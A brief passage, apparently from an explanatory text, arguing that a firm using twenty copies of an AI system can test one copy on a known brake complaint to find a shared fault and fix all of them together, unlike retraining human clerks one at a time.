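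Real copies differ somewhat because they receive different instructions and information. But the firm can find a fault they share by testing one of them with a known brake complaint. It can then correct all twenty at once, whereas it would have to retrain the clerks one by one.
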